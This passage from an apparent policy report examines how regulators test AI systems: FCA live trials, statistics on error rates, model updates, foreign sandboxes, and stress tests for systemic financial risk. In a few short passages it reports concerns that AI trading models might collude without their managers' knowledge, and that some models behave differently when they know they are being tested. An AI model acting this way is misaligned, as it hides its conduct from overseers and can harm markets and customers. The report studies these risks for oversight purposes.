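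The Sandbox Configurator is a proposed open-source tool for the middle stages. A user would pick tests from a shared library, and the software would build a test environment with a dashboard for the results. Outside developers could add tests, some free and some commercial. If authorities in several countries used the same library, their results would be easier to compare. But providers might tune their systems to the tests in the library. The Royal Statistical Society warned the FCA against relying too much on standard test data, which can give a misleading impression of performance. An authority could reduce this risk by keeping some test cases hidden from participants.

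Buscemi and colleagues also separate tests from *controls*, which are the provider's procedures for managing risk, data and changes to the software. The authority inspects the controls, and technical experts run the tests. A sandbox that only inspected controls would be cheaper and need few engineers. The authority could confirm that the bank has a procedure for correcting wrong answers, but it would not learn how often the chatbot gives them.

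### The test environment and its security

Before customers use the system, the firm tries it in a test environment. The authority has to decide whether to provide one or let the firm use its own. A shared environment helps small firms that cannot afford the computers and makes results easier to compare, but the authority then has to secure it and keep each participant's data separate. If each firm uses its own environment, the authority has less to protect but may find it hard to repeat a test.

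Choosing between synthetic and real data involves a similar trade-off. Synthetic records don't expose anyone's account, but they contain only the patterns their designers thought to include. A chatbot that handles invented overdrafts well may still fail when a real customer writes three questions in one message, one of them about a bereavement. Real records make a more revealing test, but they require stronger protection.

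A sandbox is an attractive target for attackers because it can hold several companies' trade secrets, unfinished software and lists of known weaknesses. In *Cybersecurity Of and Through Regulatory Sandboxes*, Ciarravano and Seferi recommend matching the protection to the kind of test. If the authority only gives advice, it mainly has to protect documents. If it runs a virtual test, it must also secure the computers and networks. If the test involves real people, it also needs a plan for incidents, including how to wind the test down. They also say the authority should control who can enter each part of the sandbox and record what those people do there.

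The bank's trial might have three separate stores. The first would hold the software, and the bank's engineers could open it. The second would hold the test results, and the authority's staff could open it. The independent tester could open both. The third would hold customers' names and account numbers, and nobody outside the bank could open it. If a password leaked, the log would record which files the intruder had reached.

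The FCA relies partly on confidentiality rules. It shares everything that firms submit, including their applications, with its testing partner, Advai. Advai's staff have signed confidentiality agreements and use FCA laptops and email. This keeps the material on one organisation's systems, but a successful attack on those systems could expose every participant at once.

### Live testing

In the third phase, the firm tests the system in the live market, monitors it against the risks and measures in the plan, and evaluates the findings with the FCA. Each cohort tests for about six months, depending on how long each firm needs to collect enough data.

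This arrangement costs the regulator little and leaves the bank in charge of its own customers. But the bank also decides, at least at first, which answers were errors. If an employee marks a vague explanation of a fee as acceptable, the FCA never counts it as an error. To address this, the independent tester could grade a random sample of conversations without seeing the bank's grades. If the bank and the tester often disagreed, neither could trust the error rate.

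Advai's job is wider than grading. Advai (2025) describes it as examining how firms test AI now, identifying which methods work and helping to define good practice. This quickly gives a regulator the specialists it lacks. But Advai, which responded to the 2025 consultation on the programme, also sells testing and assurance, so it has a commercial interest in which methods the FCA comes to regard as good. The FCA therefore has reason to set and publish the criteria itself, and to try more than one testing company if the pilot becomes permanent.

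The supplier is often absent from this phase. In the 2025 consultation, firms reported that suppliers were sometimes unable or unwilling to explain their algorithms, known biases or margins of error. Some firms relied only on models they had built themselves, because they could not properly examine any others. Others asked the FCA to explore what a firm must do when a supplier refuses to disclose enough. The FCA can give a bank its view on this during a trial, but the bank still has to get the information from the supplier.

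### What 3,000 cases without an error prove

Suppose the bank's chatbot handles 3,000 cases in the live test. An employee checks every answer, and none contains a serious error, which the plan defines as one that could cost a customer more than £100. This result is less reassuring than it seems because the bank expects 200,000 cases a month after launch.

If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 cases without a serious error, the limit is about 0.1%. A chatbot with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a serious error.

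At 200,000 cases a month, a rate of 0.1% means 200 serious errors a month. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the test does not rule out anything up to 200. A chatbot that makes 100 serious errors a month would pass this test without a serious error about 22% of the time.

The bank can lower the limit by checking more cases. The table assumes that each check takes five minutes.

| Cases checked, with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors a month that the result still allows | Staff time for checking |
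|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 250 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 | 833 hours |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

To lower the limit to ten errors a month, the bank would need about three full-time employees for a year. If one serious error turned up among the 3,000 cases, the limit would rise to about 0.16%, or 316 errors a month.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and a real trial is likely to break some of them.

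The limit holds only if the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the 3,000 checks count as 2,400, and the limit rises to 0.125%, or 250 errors a month.

*The cases are independent.* Suppose the 3,000 cases came from 600 customers who each asked five questions, and a chatbot that misunderstands a customer gets all five answers wrong. The bank then has evidence about only 600 conversations, so the limit is 0.5%, which allows 1,000 wrong answers a month.

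Trial results are a good guide to later performance only if the test cases resemble later ones. Customers who agree to try a new service may write more clearly than others or have simpler problems. A six-month trial may also include no market crash, large fraud or failure of the bank's payment system. Respondents to the FCA's consultation worried about such rare but severe events. Testing more ordinary cases does little to address that worry, so the bank has to simulate these events in the test environment.

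*The bank fixed the number of cases in advance.* If it instead restarted the count after each error and reported only the last 3,000 cases, the limit would be meaningless.

*The system stays the same.* This is the assumption that the bank has the least power to protect.

### When the supplier updates the model

Respondents to the FCA's consultation reported that suppliers continuously update some large models in ways users cannot see. An update might make the chatbot safer on average but introduce an error in its answers to the kind of question that matters most to the bank. The Royal Statistical Society said that small changes can shift a model's performance considerably.

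Strictly, the 3,000 cases are not evidence about the new version until someone shows that it behaves like the old one. If the supplier updates the model twice during the trial and each version handles 1,000 cases, the bank has three tests of 1,000 cases rather than one of 3,000. The limit for the version it will launch is then 0.3%, or 600 serious errors a month.

The bank can recover some of the lost evidence by storing the original 3,000 questions, putting them to the new version and having employees check every answer that differs in substance. This is much quicker than a new live trial. But a customer's stored reply may make no sense after a different answer from the chatbot, so the bank also needs to check a fresh sample of real conversations.

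It would be better to prevent the problem with a contract that requires the supplier to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, give notice before changing it and describe what changed. The FCA's 2025 proposal suggested that participants keep a history of version changes, but this is useful only if the supplier tells them about each change. Freezing a version may make the bank wait for a security fix, so the contract needs an exception for urgent repairs and a short retest after each one.

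### Monitoring and stopping rules

Even if the model stays the same, a chatbot may receive new kinds of questions after it has been tested, for example when interest rates change. Engineers call this *data drift*, meaning that the data in use moves away from the data on which the model was trained or tested. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation wanted firms to monitor outcomes more closely than the model, by recording who receives a loan, who is refused and why. The bank can do this without the supplier's help, but many outcomes become visible only after they have harmed customers.

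As an example, the FCA's proposal suggested that a lender monitor approval rates, interest rates for different groups and regions, lending to small businesses, and defaults in good and bad economic conditions. The lender could also have employees review decisions, set up a "stop button" procedure, and limit the number of loans during the test. A low limit protects more people but slows the collection of evidence.

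The authority and the firm must decide in advance what will stop the test. For errors that nobody can undo, such as a large payment to a criminal, one case should be enough to pause it. For lesser errors, a rule that strict would end many good trials. Suppose the bank and the FCA would accept two serious errors in every 10,000 cases and consider 20 unacceptable. In a trial of 3,000 cases, the two possible rules would work as follows.

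| Rule | Chance of stopping a chatbot with 2 errors per 10,000 cases | Chance of stopping a chatbot with 20 errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first serious error | 45% | 99.8% |
| Stop at the third serious error | 2% | 94% |

The second rule is much less likely to halt the trial of a good product and still catches most bad ones, but two customers can be harmed before the bank has to act. A sensible compromise is to investigate the first error while the trial continues under closer supervision, and to pause at the third. If the first error reveals a fault that will obviously recur, the bank should pause immediately.

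Someone also has to be able to enforce the rule. The bank can usually act faster than the FCA, but it loses more by stopping. The FCA has kept complete discretion to suspend or end a firm's participation. A firm must also discuss any material change in its use of AI with the FCA, and the change may affect its place. Ending a firm's participation does not switch off the product. To do that, the FCA would need the bank's agreement or would have to use its ordinary powers. The plan should also provide for customers who are in the middle of a conversation when the test stops. If no employee is free to take over, stopping the chatbot may leave a person in debt trouble without an answer.

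### The exit report

An exit report is more useful the more precisely it describes the test. A finding that "the chatbot performed well" would not help another authority. A useful report on the bank's trial would include the model version, the number of cases and how the bank selected them, the definition of a serious error, any changes made during the trial, and what the supplier declined to disclose. Buscemi and colleagues propose that the national authority coordinate the report with the participant and then monitor the system after it enters the market, since the system may change again.

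AI Live Testing does not lead to a certificate, and the FCA describes it as exploratory, not as an audit. The FCA will publish an evaluation of the whole pilot in early 2027. It has already used lessons from the pilot in its *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices published on 19 October, before the second cohort was due to finish. The examples come from AI Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, ordinary supervision and other contact with the industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that the guidance concentrates on the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running).

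General guidance of this kind reaches every firm and protects the participants' secrets, but readers cannot check how many trials support a piece of advice or how serious the failures were. Most respondents to the 2025 consultation wanted shared lessons, and there were repeated requests for anonymised case studies. Case studies would be more useful, although in a cohort of eight, competitors might easily guess which firm was testing agentic payments.

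Firms also asked the FCA to keep the programme separate from its supervision. LawFuel expects supervisors to examine firms' use of AI more closely after the October guidance. A participant may then worry that supervisors will use a fault it disclosed during the programme as an example of poor practice to look for at other firms or in its own business. The FCA could reduce that concern by stating which staff see the test results and when they must pass them on.

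### The AI Airlock for medical devices

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). Unlike the FCA's participants, companies in the Airlock are preparing their products for a formal approval process. The main question is therefore what evidence would show that an AI device is safe, and whether the existing rules require it.

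The programme's first phase had already shown how different these questions are from a bank's. It covered systems that invent medical facts, explanations that doctors can use, and ways to monitor a device after its sale. Monitoring is particularly important for hospitals, because a device that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with older scanners or different patients.

The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced the agency's latest extension, a sandbox for mental health products that began on 23 November 2026 and is now taking applications. The MHRA runs it jointly with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the health service. The MHRA cites research in which 37% of adults had turned to a chatbot for help with their wellbeing or mental health. Whether the law treats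 such a chatbot as a medical device depends on whether its purpose is medical.

This makes eligibility harder to decide than in finance. The sandbox may miss the general chatbots that many distressed people use if it admits only products that their makers describe as medical, but if it admits everything, the MHRA will spend time on products it has no power to regulate. The partnership with NICE has a clearer benefit, because a company can find out at the same time what evidence it needs to sell a product legally and to persuade the health service that the product is worth using.

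### Spain's pilot for high-risk systems

Spain set up a pilot through Royal Decree 817/2023, before the AI Act became law. Companies in the pilot applied the Act's planned requirements to their own systems, and in 2025 the government chose twelve high-risk systems to take part. Ciarravano and Seferi count the Spanish scheme among the early pilots of the sandboxes that the Act now requires.

The FCA tests whether a product works acceptably under existing rules, while Spain's pilot tested whether companies could put the Act's rules into practice at all. Participants worked through duties in areas such as risk management, data, records and human oversight, then assessed their own compliance. The main result was practical guidance. In December 2025, the Spanish agency that supervises AI published 16 guides to the Act that drew on the pilot.

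Publishing the guides was an inexpensive way for Spain to share what twelve participants had learned with thousands of other companies. Self-assessment is weaker evidence about the systems, because a company can follow every step in a guide and still misjudge how often its product fails. Early guides also go out of date quickly, and Spain will have to revise its own to match the 2026 amendments to the Act.

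### Hong Kong's generative AI sandbox

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, opened its sandbox for generative AI in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. Cyberport supplies the computing power, and the HKMA gives participating banks feedback on their plans. The first cohort had 10 banks and 15 uses, mostly in risk management, fraud prevention and customer service. The second, which the HKMA announced in October 2025, had 20 banks and 27 uses.

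The programme resembles the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox more than AI Live Testing, because much of the work takes place in a test environment before launch. Unlike that sandbox, it admits technology companies as the banks' partners. A bank that finds a fault can ask the partner's engineers about it during the trial, which may save weeks of guessing. But partners join voluntarily, so the most reluctant suppliers are unlikely to take part.

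In its report on the first cohort, the HKMA described methods for reducing invented answers, such as making a model draw on the bank's own documents and using a second model to check the first. It then encouraged the second cohort to develop such "AI versus AI" checks. These checks let a bank examine far more cases than its employees could read. But two similar models may make the same mistake, so 60,000 cases checked by a model are not equivalent to 60,000 checked by competent people. The bank needs to measure how many planted errors the checking model misses and adjust the error limit to account for them.

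### Singapore's pairing of deployers and testers

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran in early 2025, gave independent testers the central role. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI, paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing companies. The authority acted mainly as an organiser and offered no exemption from the law. Singapore continued the work as a permanent sandbox from July 2025.

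Using many testers keeps one company from having too much influence over what counts as good testing, and it shows which methods work in several settings. But it also makes testing less consistent. Two testers may define a serious error differently, and a deployer that pays its own tester may prefer a lenient definition. An authority that copies this model should require all testers to report the same few measures.

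The organisers' 2025 report on the pilot found that suitable test data rarely existed in advance, so deployers and testers had to create it for each use, often with help from experts in the field. The report also recommended using language models as judges cautiously, with people checking a sample of their decisions.

Another finding was that looking only at a system's final answers may not be enough. A bank's chatbot that misstates a fee may have found the wrong document, misread the right one, or passed a correct answer through a faulty filter. A tester who can inspect each step can tell the bank what to repair. The bank can give the tester access to its document store, filters and logs, but only the supplier can give access to the model.

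## Testing for financial systemic risk: what a cohort would have to do

In AI Live Testing, the FCA examines each firm's use of AI separately, so the trials do not show what would happen if several firms' systems failed at the same time.

### How AI could threaten the financial system

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, described four channels through which AI could create such risks in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025): shared suppliers, similar behaviour in markets, AI in core lending and insurance decisions, and cyber attack. It assumed that well-run firms can still cause a crisis together. A firm that reacts sensibly to a shock often has neither the information nor the incentive to consider what happens if everyone reacts the same way.

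Financial firms generally rent the largest models because building one takes enormous investment. If many banks relied on rented models to serve customers, an outage at one or two suppliers could stop urgent payments at all of them. Similarly, in July 2024, a flawed update from the security software company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide IT outage that interrupted important banking and payment services. A bank can test on its own whether it could manage without its supplier for a day, but not whether its backup could also serve the customers of five other banks.

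In markets, AI systems that use the same data or have similar designs may take similar positions and then sell at the same time. The FPC also worried that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and help to cause it, or that several models might learn to collude without their managers' knowledge. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, repeated the warning about collusion in November 2026 (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A fund that tests its system alone normally takes market prices as given, because its own sales are too small to move them much. The test therefore leaves out the main danger, which is that prices will fall if twenty funds sell at once.

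The lending channel works more slowly. Suppose a widely used model underestimates how often self-employed borrowers default. A bank that uses the model will lend to them a little too cheaply, and any one bank could survive the losses. If most banks use it, they all take losses at the same time and cut lending to everyone. The FPC compared this with the years before the 2008 crisis, when the financial industry collectively mispriced risk.

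The fourth channel is cyber attack. An attacker who finds a weakness in a common model can exploit it at every bank that uses the model. The FPC gave this channel more weight in June 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the most advanced models can increasingly find and exploit software faults at scale, so firms have to repair their own software faster and more often. The committee judged that these repairs could become a systemic risk, because they make errors and outages more likely. A supervisor examining one bank would probably praise it for installing a repair on the first night, but if every bank did so and the repair was faulty, they would all have the same outage.

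Most of these dangers still lie ahead. The FPC found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core lending or trading decisions, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). One important reason was that firms thought the systems too unpredictable for such work. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey, published in October, in which 80% of the firms that answered in full used AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal) to support decisions that people still controlled. The survey's categories overlap: 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

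By November the FPC was more concerned about how agents behave together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups, and warns that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together.

### Why eight good results can hide a crisis

Suppose eight banks each have a 2% chance that their AI system fails in any quarter, and that the financial system could cope with three failures at once but not four. If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly *k* failures is C(8, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(8 − *k*), where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks from eight. The terms for four to eight failures add up to about 0.001%, so four or more systems would fail in the same quarter about once in 95,000 quarters, or 24,000 years.

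Now suppose that six of the eight banks buy from the same supplier and fail exactly when it does. The supplier fails in 2% of quarters, so at least six banks fail together once every 50 quarters, or 12.5 years. A joint failure is now about 1,900 times as likely, yet a tester at any one bank would still measure a failure rate of 2%. The average number of failures across the eight banks also stays at 0.16 a quarter.

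The result does not depend much on the extreme assumption that six banks fail exactly when the supplier does. Banks also make mistakes of their own, so in the table the supplier causes only part of the six banks' risk, while each bank's total risk stays at 2%.

| How often the shared supplier fails | Each bank's chance of failure | Four or more banks fail together |
|---|---|---|
| No shared supplier | 2% | Once in 95,000 quarters |
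| 0.2% of quarters | 2% | Once in 500 quarters |
| 1% of quarters | 2% | Once in 100 quarters |
| 2% of quarters | 2% | Once in 50 quarters |

Even if the supplier accounts for only a tenth of each bank's risk, it accounts for nearly all of the risk that the banks fail together.

An authority is unlikely to discover this just by watching, because the supplier has only about a 4% chance of failing during a six-month trial. The authority therefore has to cause or simulate a failure while it monitors all eight banks. It then learns what a failure would do, but not how often to expect one.

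### Choosing the cohort

The FCA chose its second cohort partly for variety, but a systemic-risk cohort needs members that are alike in the respect the authority wants to test.

The authority would first ask a large group of firms which model they use and for what, which version they run, whose computers it runs on, and what they would use if it stopped working. It would also have to ask what their suppliers rely on, because two banks may buy chatbots from different software companies that both rent the same model, and neither bank may know that the other depends on it.

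From the answers, the authority could pick six banks that depend on one model and, for comparison, two that use a different one. If all eight banks' systems give worse answers on the same morning, the cause is probably something in the market or in customers' behaviour. If only the six banks' systems do, the cause is probably the model they share. What the banks use the model for matters as well as who supplies it, because no one would be harmed if every bank lost an AI system that drafts marketing emails. The authority should look for services that customers or markets could not do without for long, such as payments, fraud checks and credit for businesses.

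Every member then has to face the same scenario at the same time. The authority would write the scenario, such as the loss of the model at ten in the morning on the last Friday of the month, when many people receive their pay. It would also define failure for all members, because it could not add up their results if one bank counted an outage from the first wrong answer and another from the first complaint. Firms should know the week of the test but not the hour, so that they don't have extra staff waiting.

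The scenario also needs more than one round, because a single round tests each of the eight firms separately and misses how their actions affect one another. After the first round, the authority adds up what the firms did, works out the effect on prices, phone lines and backup systems, and gives every firm the new conditions to react to.

The authority needs to know when each firm's service stopped and restarted so that it can combine the results into a single timeline. If six banks lose their chatbots during the same two hours, they may have nowhere to send their customers, whereas two-hour outages on different days would be a nuisance. A firm's own report might reduce these times to an average, which would not show whether its outages overlapped with those of other firms.

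### A supplier outage

An outage is the easiest test to arrange, because the supplier doesn't have to switch anything off. Each bank's engineers block their own connection to the model, first in a test environment and later, perhaps, for a small share of real customers. The banks record how long they take to notice and to switch to a backup, and which services they lose in the meantime.

The most useful finding would be about the backups. Suppose each of the six banks has a backup model that works 80% of the time when the main one fails. If the backups fail independently, an outage at the main supplier has a 1.7% chance of leaving four or more banks without any service. The main supplier fails in 2% of quarters, so this would happen about once in 2,900 quarters.

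But suppose all six have chosen the same backup supplier, and there is a 20% chance that it will be overloaded when they all switch to it. Then all six lose service together about once in 250 quarters. Each bank's risk is 0.4% a quarter in both cases. A bank that tests its backup alone will find it works well, because the other five are not using it that day.

The same problem affects staffing. If six banks each plan to hire 200 temporary staff from the same call centre company, and the company has only 400, four of the plans will fail.

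A blocked connection is simpler than most real outages, in which a service may slow down, answer some requests and reject others, or fail again when every customer reconnects. The supplier's engineers know which of these patterns are likely and could help write a better scenario, but a useful first test can go ahead without them.

### A faulty update that reaches everyone

A supplier's faulty update is harder to notice than an outage because the model keeps producing output, which the banks may trust for weeks.

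To test this, the supplier would plant a fault in a version of the model and deliver it to all six banks' test environments as though it were a routine update. The banks would know that a fault might come, but not what it was. The authority would measure how long each bank took to find the fault, whether it could return to the old version, and whether it warned anyone else. The warning may matter most, because the first bank to notice could spare the other banks days of errors. Without the supplier, the authority could imitate some faults by altering the model's answers on their way to the bank, but it would have to guess how such a model goes wrong.

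Lending shows why the banks should pool their results. Suppose the update makes the model predict that 3% of a certain group of borrowers will default, when the true figure is 4%. Each bank runs the model on 1,000 old loans to this group with known outcomes. The model predicts 30 defaults, but there were actually 40. If the true rate were 3%, a bank would still see 40 or more defaults about 4% of the time by chance. A bank that monitors dozens of groups will therefore see gaps like this regularly and may well ignore this one.

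Together, the six banks have 6,000 loans. The model predicted 180 defaults among them, but 240 were recorded. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 100,000 tests. Someone only has to add up the banks' numbers to find the fault, and no bank has to be more careful than before.

This calculation treats each default as independent, but in a recession defaults rise together at every bank, even if the model is sound. If the two banks with a different model underestimate defaults by the same amount on similar loans, the economy is a more likely explanation than a fault in the model.

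### Simulated markets with AI traders

Nobody can crash a real bond market to see how AI traders respond, so this test has to use a simulated one. A simple example shows what testers would look for. Eight funds each sell their bonds when the price has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. Bad news then lowers the price by 3%.

If the funds' limits are 3%, 5%, 7% and so on up to 17%, only the first fund sells and the price ends 4% down. If all eight have a limit of 3%, they all sell and the price ends 11% down. Each fund has a reasonable rule for limiting its own losses, and a test of any one fund would show the rule working properly.

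AI traders could end up with similar limits because they reason in similar ways. They could also imitate one another, which economists call herding. Researchers tested herding among language models in a laboratory market that copied a 2009 experiment with human traders as closely as possible. Each trader received a private signal about whether to buy or sell, saw the earlier trades, and then bought, sold or did nothing. The researchers used 32 AI traders, in four sessions of eight for each version of the market. Each trader's decision was the average response of four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

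In the first version of the market, the price always reflected what earlier traders had revealed, so a trader gained nothing by following them. In the second, traders knew that something had happened to change the asset's value, and that any earlier trade had a 95% chance of coming from an informed trader. The market maker, who set the price, thought it only 15% likely that anything had happened, and so put the chance that an earlier trade was informed at about 14%. The price therefore reacted too little to earlier trades, which gave traders a reason to follow them.

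A numerical example shows why following the crowd then makes sense. Say the asset is worth £50 if nothing has happened. If something has, it is worth either £100 or nothing, with equal chances. Private signals are right 70% of the time. After two purchases, the market maker's price is about £56. A third trader with a bad signal would still value the asset at about £68, because two informed traders have probably received good signals, and so should buy. But a third trader with a good signal would buy too, so the market maker can't tell from the purchase which signal the trader had, and the price doesn't reflect the bad one.

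The AI traders relied on their own signals more than the human traders had, which is reassuring about bubbles that grow through imitation. But when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, as a real fund certainly would, they could be led to herd where herding was profitable. The experiment also provides little evidence about traders that share a supplier, because averaging four models' answers removes the differences between models that a supervisor would want to compare. Systems built on one model could all sell at once without imitating each other, because they interpret the same news in the same way.

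Project Logos may help with some of this. The Bank of England runs it with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The project compares language models with simple rule-based programs as managers of investment portfolios in a simulated market, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Its aims include finding out what makes the agents' decisions similar, how that similarity amplifies a shock, and whether anything can be done about it, according to the project's summary sheet, BIS's *Project Logos*. The project was still under way in June 2026, and BIS had announced no results.

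A cohort could go further by using the firms' own systems. Each fund would connect its trading agent to a simulated exchange run by the authority, without revealing how the agent works. The authority would run the same shock with all the agents on one model, with a mixture of models, and with a rule that halts trading after a steep fall. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability suggests examining market-wide "kill switches" of this kind, and asks whether designers could build public goals into the agents' own objectives. The authority could use the simulation to find out whether a halt calms the agents or makes them all rush to sell before trading stops.

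### What the Bank already does

The Bank has some experience with such exercises. Its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended in November 2024, tested how about 50 firms would respond to a severe market shock lasting ten days. They included banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. Firms told the Bank what they would sell and whom they would ask for loans. The Bank then combined their answers and presented the consequences to them in a second round.

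The second round makes such an exercise worthwhile. The Bank found that many investment firms were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, and that the market for sterling corporate bonds could seize up. No firm could have discovered the mismatch over loans alone, because each plan was sensible if the other side agreed to it. The Bank has since used the results in its work on making borrowing against government bonds more resilient.

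The exercise had no pass mark, and it relied on cooperation from firms the Bank does not supervise, such as hedge funds. This probably made the firms more candid, but it also meant that the Bank could not order every important participant to join.

The Bank's 2024 cyber stress test examined how firms would respond to a severe attack and restore their services, which depends more on engineers, spare systems and communication than on money. It is a closer model for a supplier outage or a faulty update than the market exercise, which is better suited to AI traders. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that authorities should now treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely, and should improve their tools for testing for it in advance.

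Neither exercise was designed to test AI. The Bank's second system-wide exercise, due to finish in 2027, concerns private markets, such as loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but this tests investors' exposure to the AI industry, not AI systems that make decisions. Turmoil caused by AI is one of several options for the next exercise, and the Bank had not chosen one by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

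### Whether a cohort would work in practice

Eight banks are a large part of British retail banking but a small part of the bond market, where many of the important traders are funds based abroad. Some of the relevant systems do not belong to financial firms. The FPC's November assessment considered agents that act for consumers, and Business Quarter reports the FPC's concern that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits. If a million savers' agents all withdrew money from a weak-looking bank on the same evening, the bank would lose deposits faster than in a traditional run. A cohort of banks could simulate the withdrawals, but it would not include the companies that make the agents.

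Competition law is a more manageable problem. British law restricts agreements between competitors, and exchanging sensitive information can count as one. Six banks that told one another how they set loan prices, or which bonds they would sell first, would be taking a serious legal risk even if a regulator had invited them to do so. The authority can avoid most of this risk by collecting each firm's results itself and returning only the combined figures. Firms can discuss technical faults in the supplier's model more freely, but a lawyer should be present, and the authority should agree the arrangements with the competition regulator beforehand.

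The authority also has to protect the information. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 generally prevents British financial regulators from disclosing firms' confidential information without consent, although they can publish summaries that do not identify anyone. Such summaries are hard to produce for a small cohort. If the authority publishes a total for three funds, two of them can share their figures and work out the third's. The authority should also delay publishing a shared fault until the supplier has repaired it.

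*Realism* is harder to achieve. Fully autonomous AI traders are not yet common, and traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) thought the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep people in the job for a while. Some firms would therefore have to enter prototypes. The systems may also behave differently because they are being tested, as Breeden notes some models already do. A simulated exchange should be as much like a real one as possible, including delays and irrelevant news.

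Another weakness of the market simulation is that its policy conclusion depends on how much each sale lowers the price. Nobody can measure this properly in calm conditions, and an authority cannot cause a panic to measure it. The example of the eight funds assumed that each sale lowers the price by one percentage point. If the effect is only 0.2 points, the price falls 4.6% when the funds have identical limits, which most investors could bear. If it is two points, the price falls 19% even when the limits are spread out, because each sale pushes the price down to the next fund's limit.

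A cohort can use past crises as a guide, and should publish results for a range of values, including those for which its preferred remedy fails. It can then show which combinations of systems are fragile, but it cannot give a believable probability that they will cause a crisis.

### The demand for AI stress tests

In January 2026 a committee of MPs called for the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, a simpler measure than a systemic-risk cohort. The tests would prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The MPs also wanted the Treasury to designate the main suppliers as critical third parties. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) followed an inquiry that received 84 written submissions and letters from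 six large AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The committee complained that the authorities were waiting to see what happened while AI spread. More than three-quarters of British financial firms already used AI, and the committee warned that waiting risked "serious harm" to the public and the economy, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

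In the Bank's reply of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejects the description "wait and see" but agrees that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI. She said the Bank was analysing a range of ways AI might affect the economy and markets, so that its broader stress tests would cover them. It was also working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests, and studying with foreign partners when AI traders might herd.

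The letter does not promise a separate AI stress test or give a date for one. The Bank's position was reasonable in the spring, because its own committee had just found little dangerous use of advanced AI, and a stress test of systems that firms have not yet adopted would be largely guesswork. But the same committee expected adoption to accelerate, and a system-wide exercise takes well over a year to design and run. If the Bank waits until AI traders are common, the results will arrive too late to influence how firms build them. The MPs were right about the timing, even if calling the Bank's approach "wait and see" was unfair given the research already under way.

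The FCA's reply referred to its Supercharged Sandbox, among other work (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). This does not really answer the recommendation, because a firm that experiments with its own product on borrowed computers learns nothing about what its competitors' products would do on the same day.

For the MPs' purpose, a stress test is better than a sandbox. It can include 50 firms instead of eight, it covers firms that use little AI themselves but would suffer from other firms' mistakes, and supervisors already know how to run one. It can also show whether a bank has enough cash and capital to survive an AI-driven fall in the market, which a trial of a chatbot or a trading agent cannot do.

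A market stress test usually asks people what they would do in a given scenario. The head of trading at a pension fund can say fairly well what the fund's own staff would do. If an AI agent makes the decisions, the head of trading can only guess, and will probably assume that the agent would do what its designers intended. The only reliable way to find out how the agent would respond is to run it in the scenario.

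A small cohort could supply that missing evidence. Before the Bank's next system-wide exercise, six or eight firms could run their agents through a draft of its scenario on a simulated exchange, and the Bank could use the measured responses in place of the managers' guesses. The outage test could start sooner, since it requires only the banks and an agreed date. A realistic test of a faulty update would come last, because a supplier would have to agree to break its own model on purpose while a regulator watches.

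## Testing general-purpose models for large-scale harm

A sandbox trial shows how a product behaves in one use. It is poorly suited to testing a model for systemic risk, because that risk comes from what the model can do for anyone who has access to it. If a model can guide an amateur through an attack on a water company, the attacker might reach it through a bank's chatbot, a programming tool or a downloaded copy. The bank's trial could succeed without making the attack any less likely.

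The EU's sandboxes are also limited to testing AI systems, as the one that the AI Office may set up would be. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that no provider has to use them. The models themselves are tested under other arrangements, some voluntary and some mandatory.

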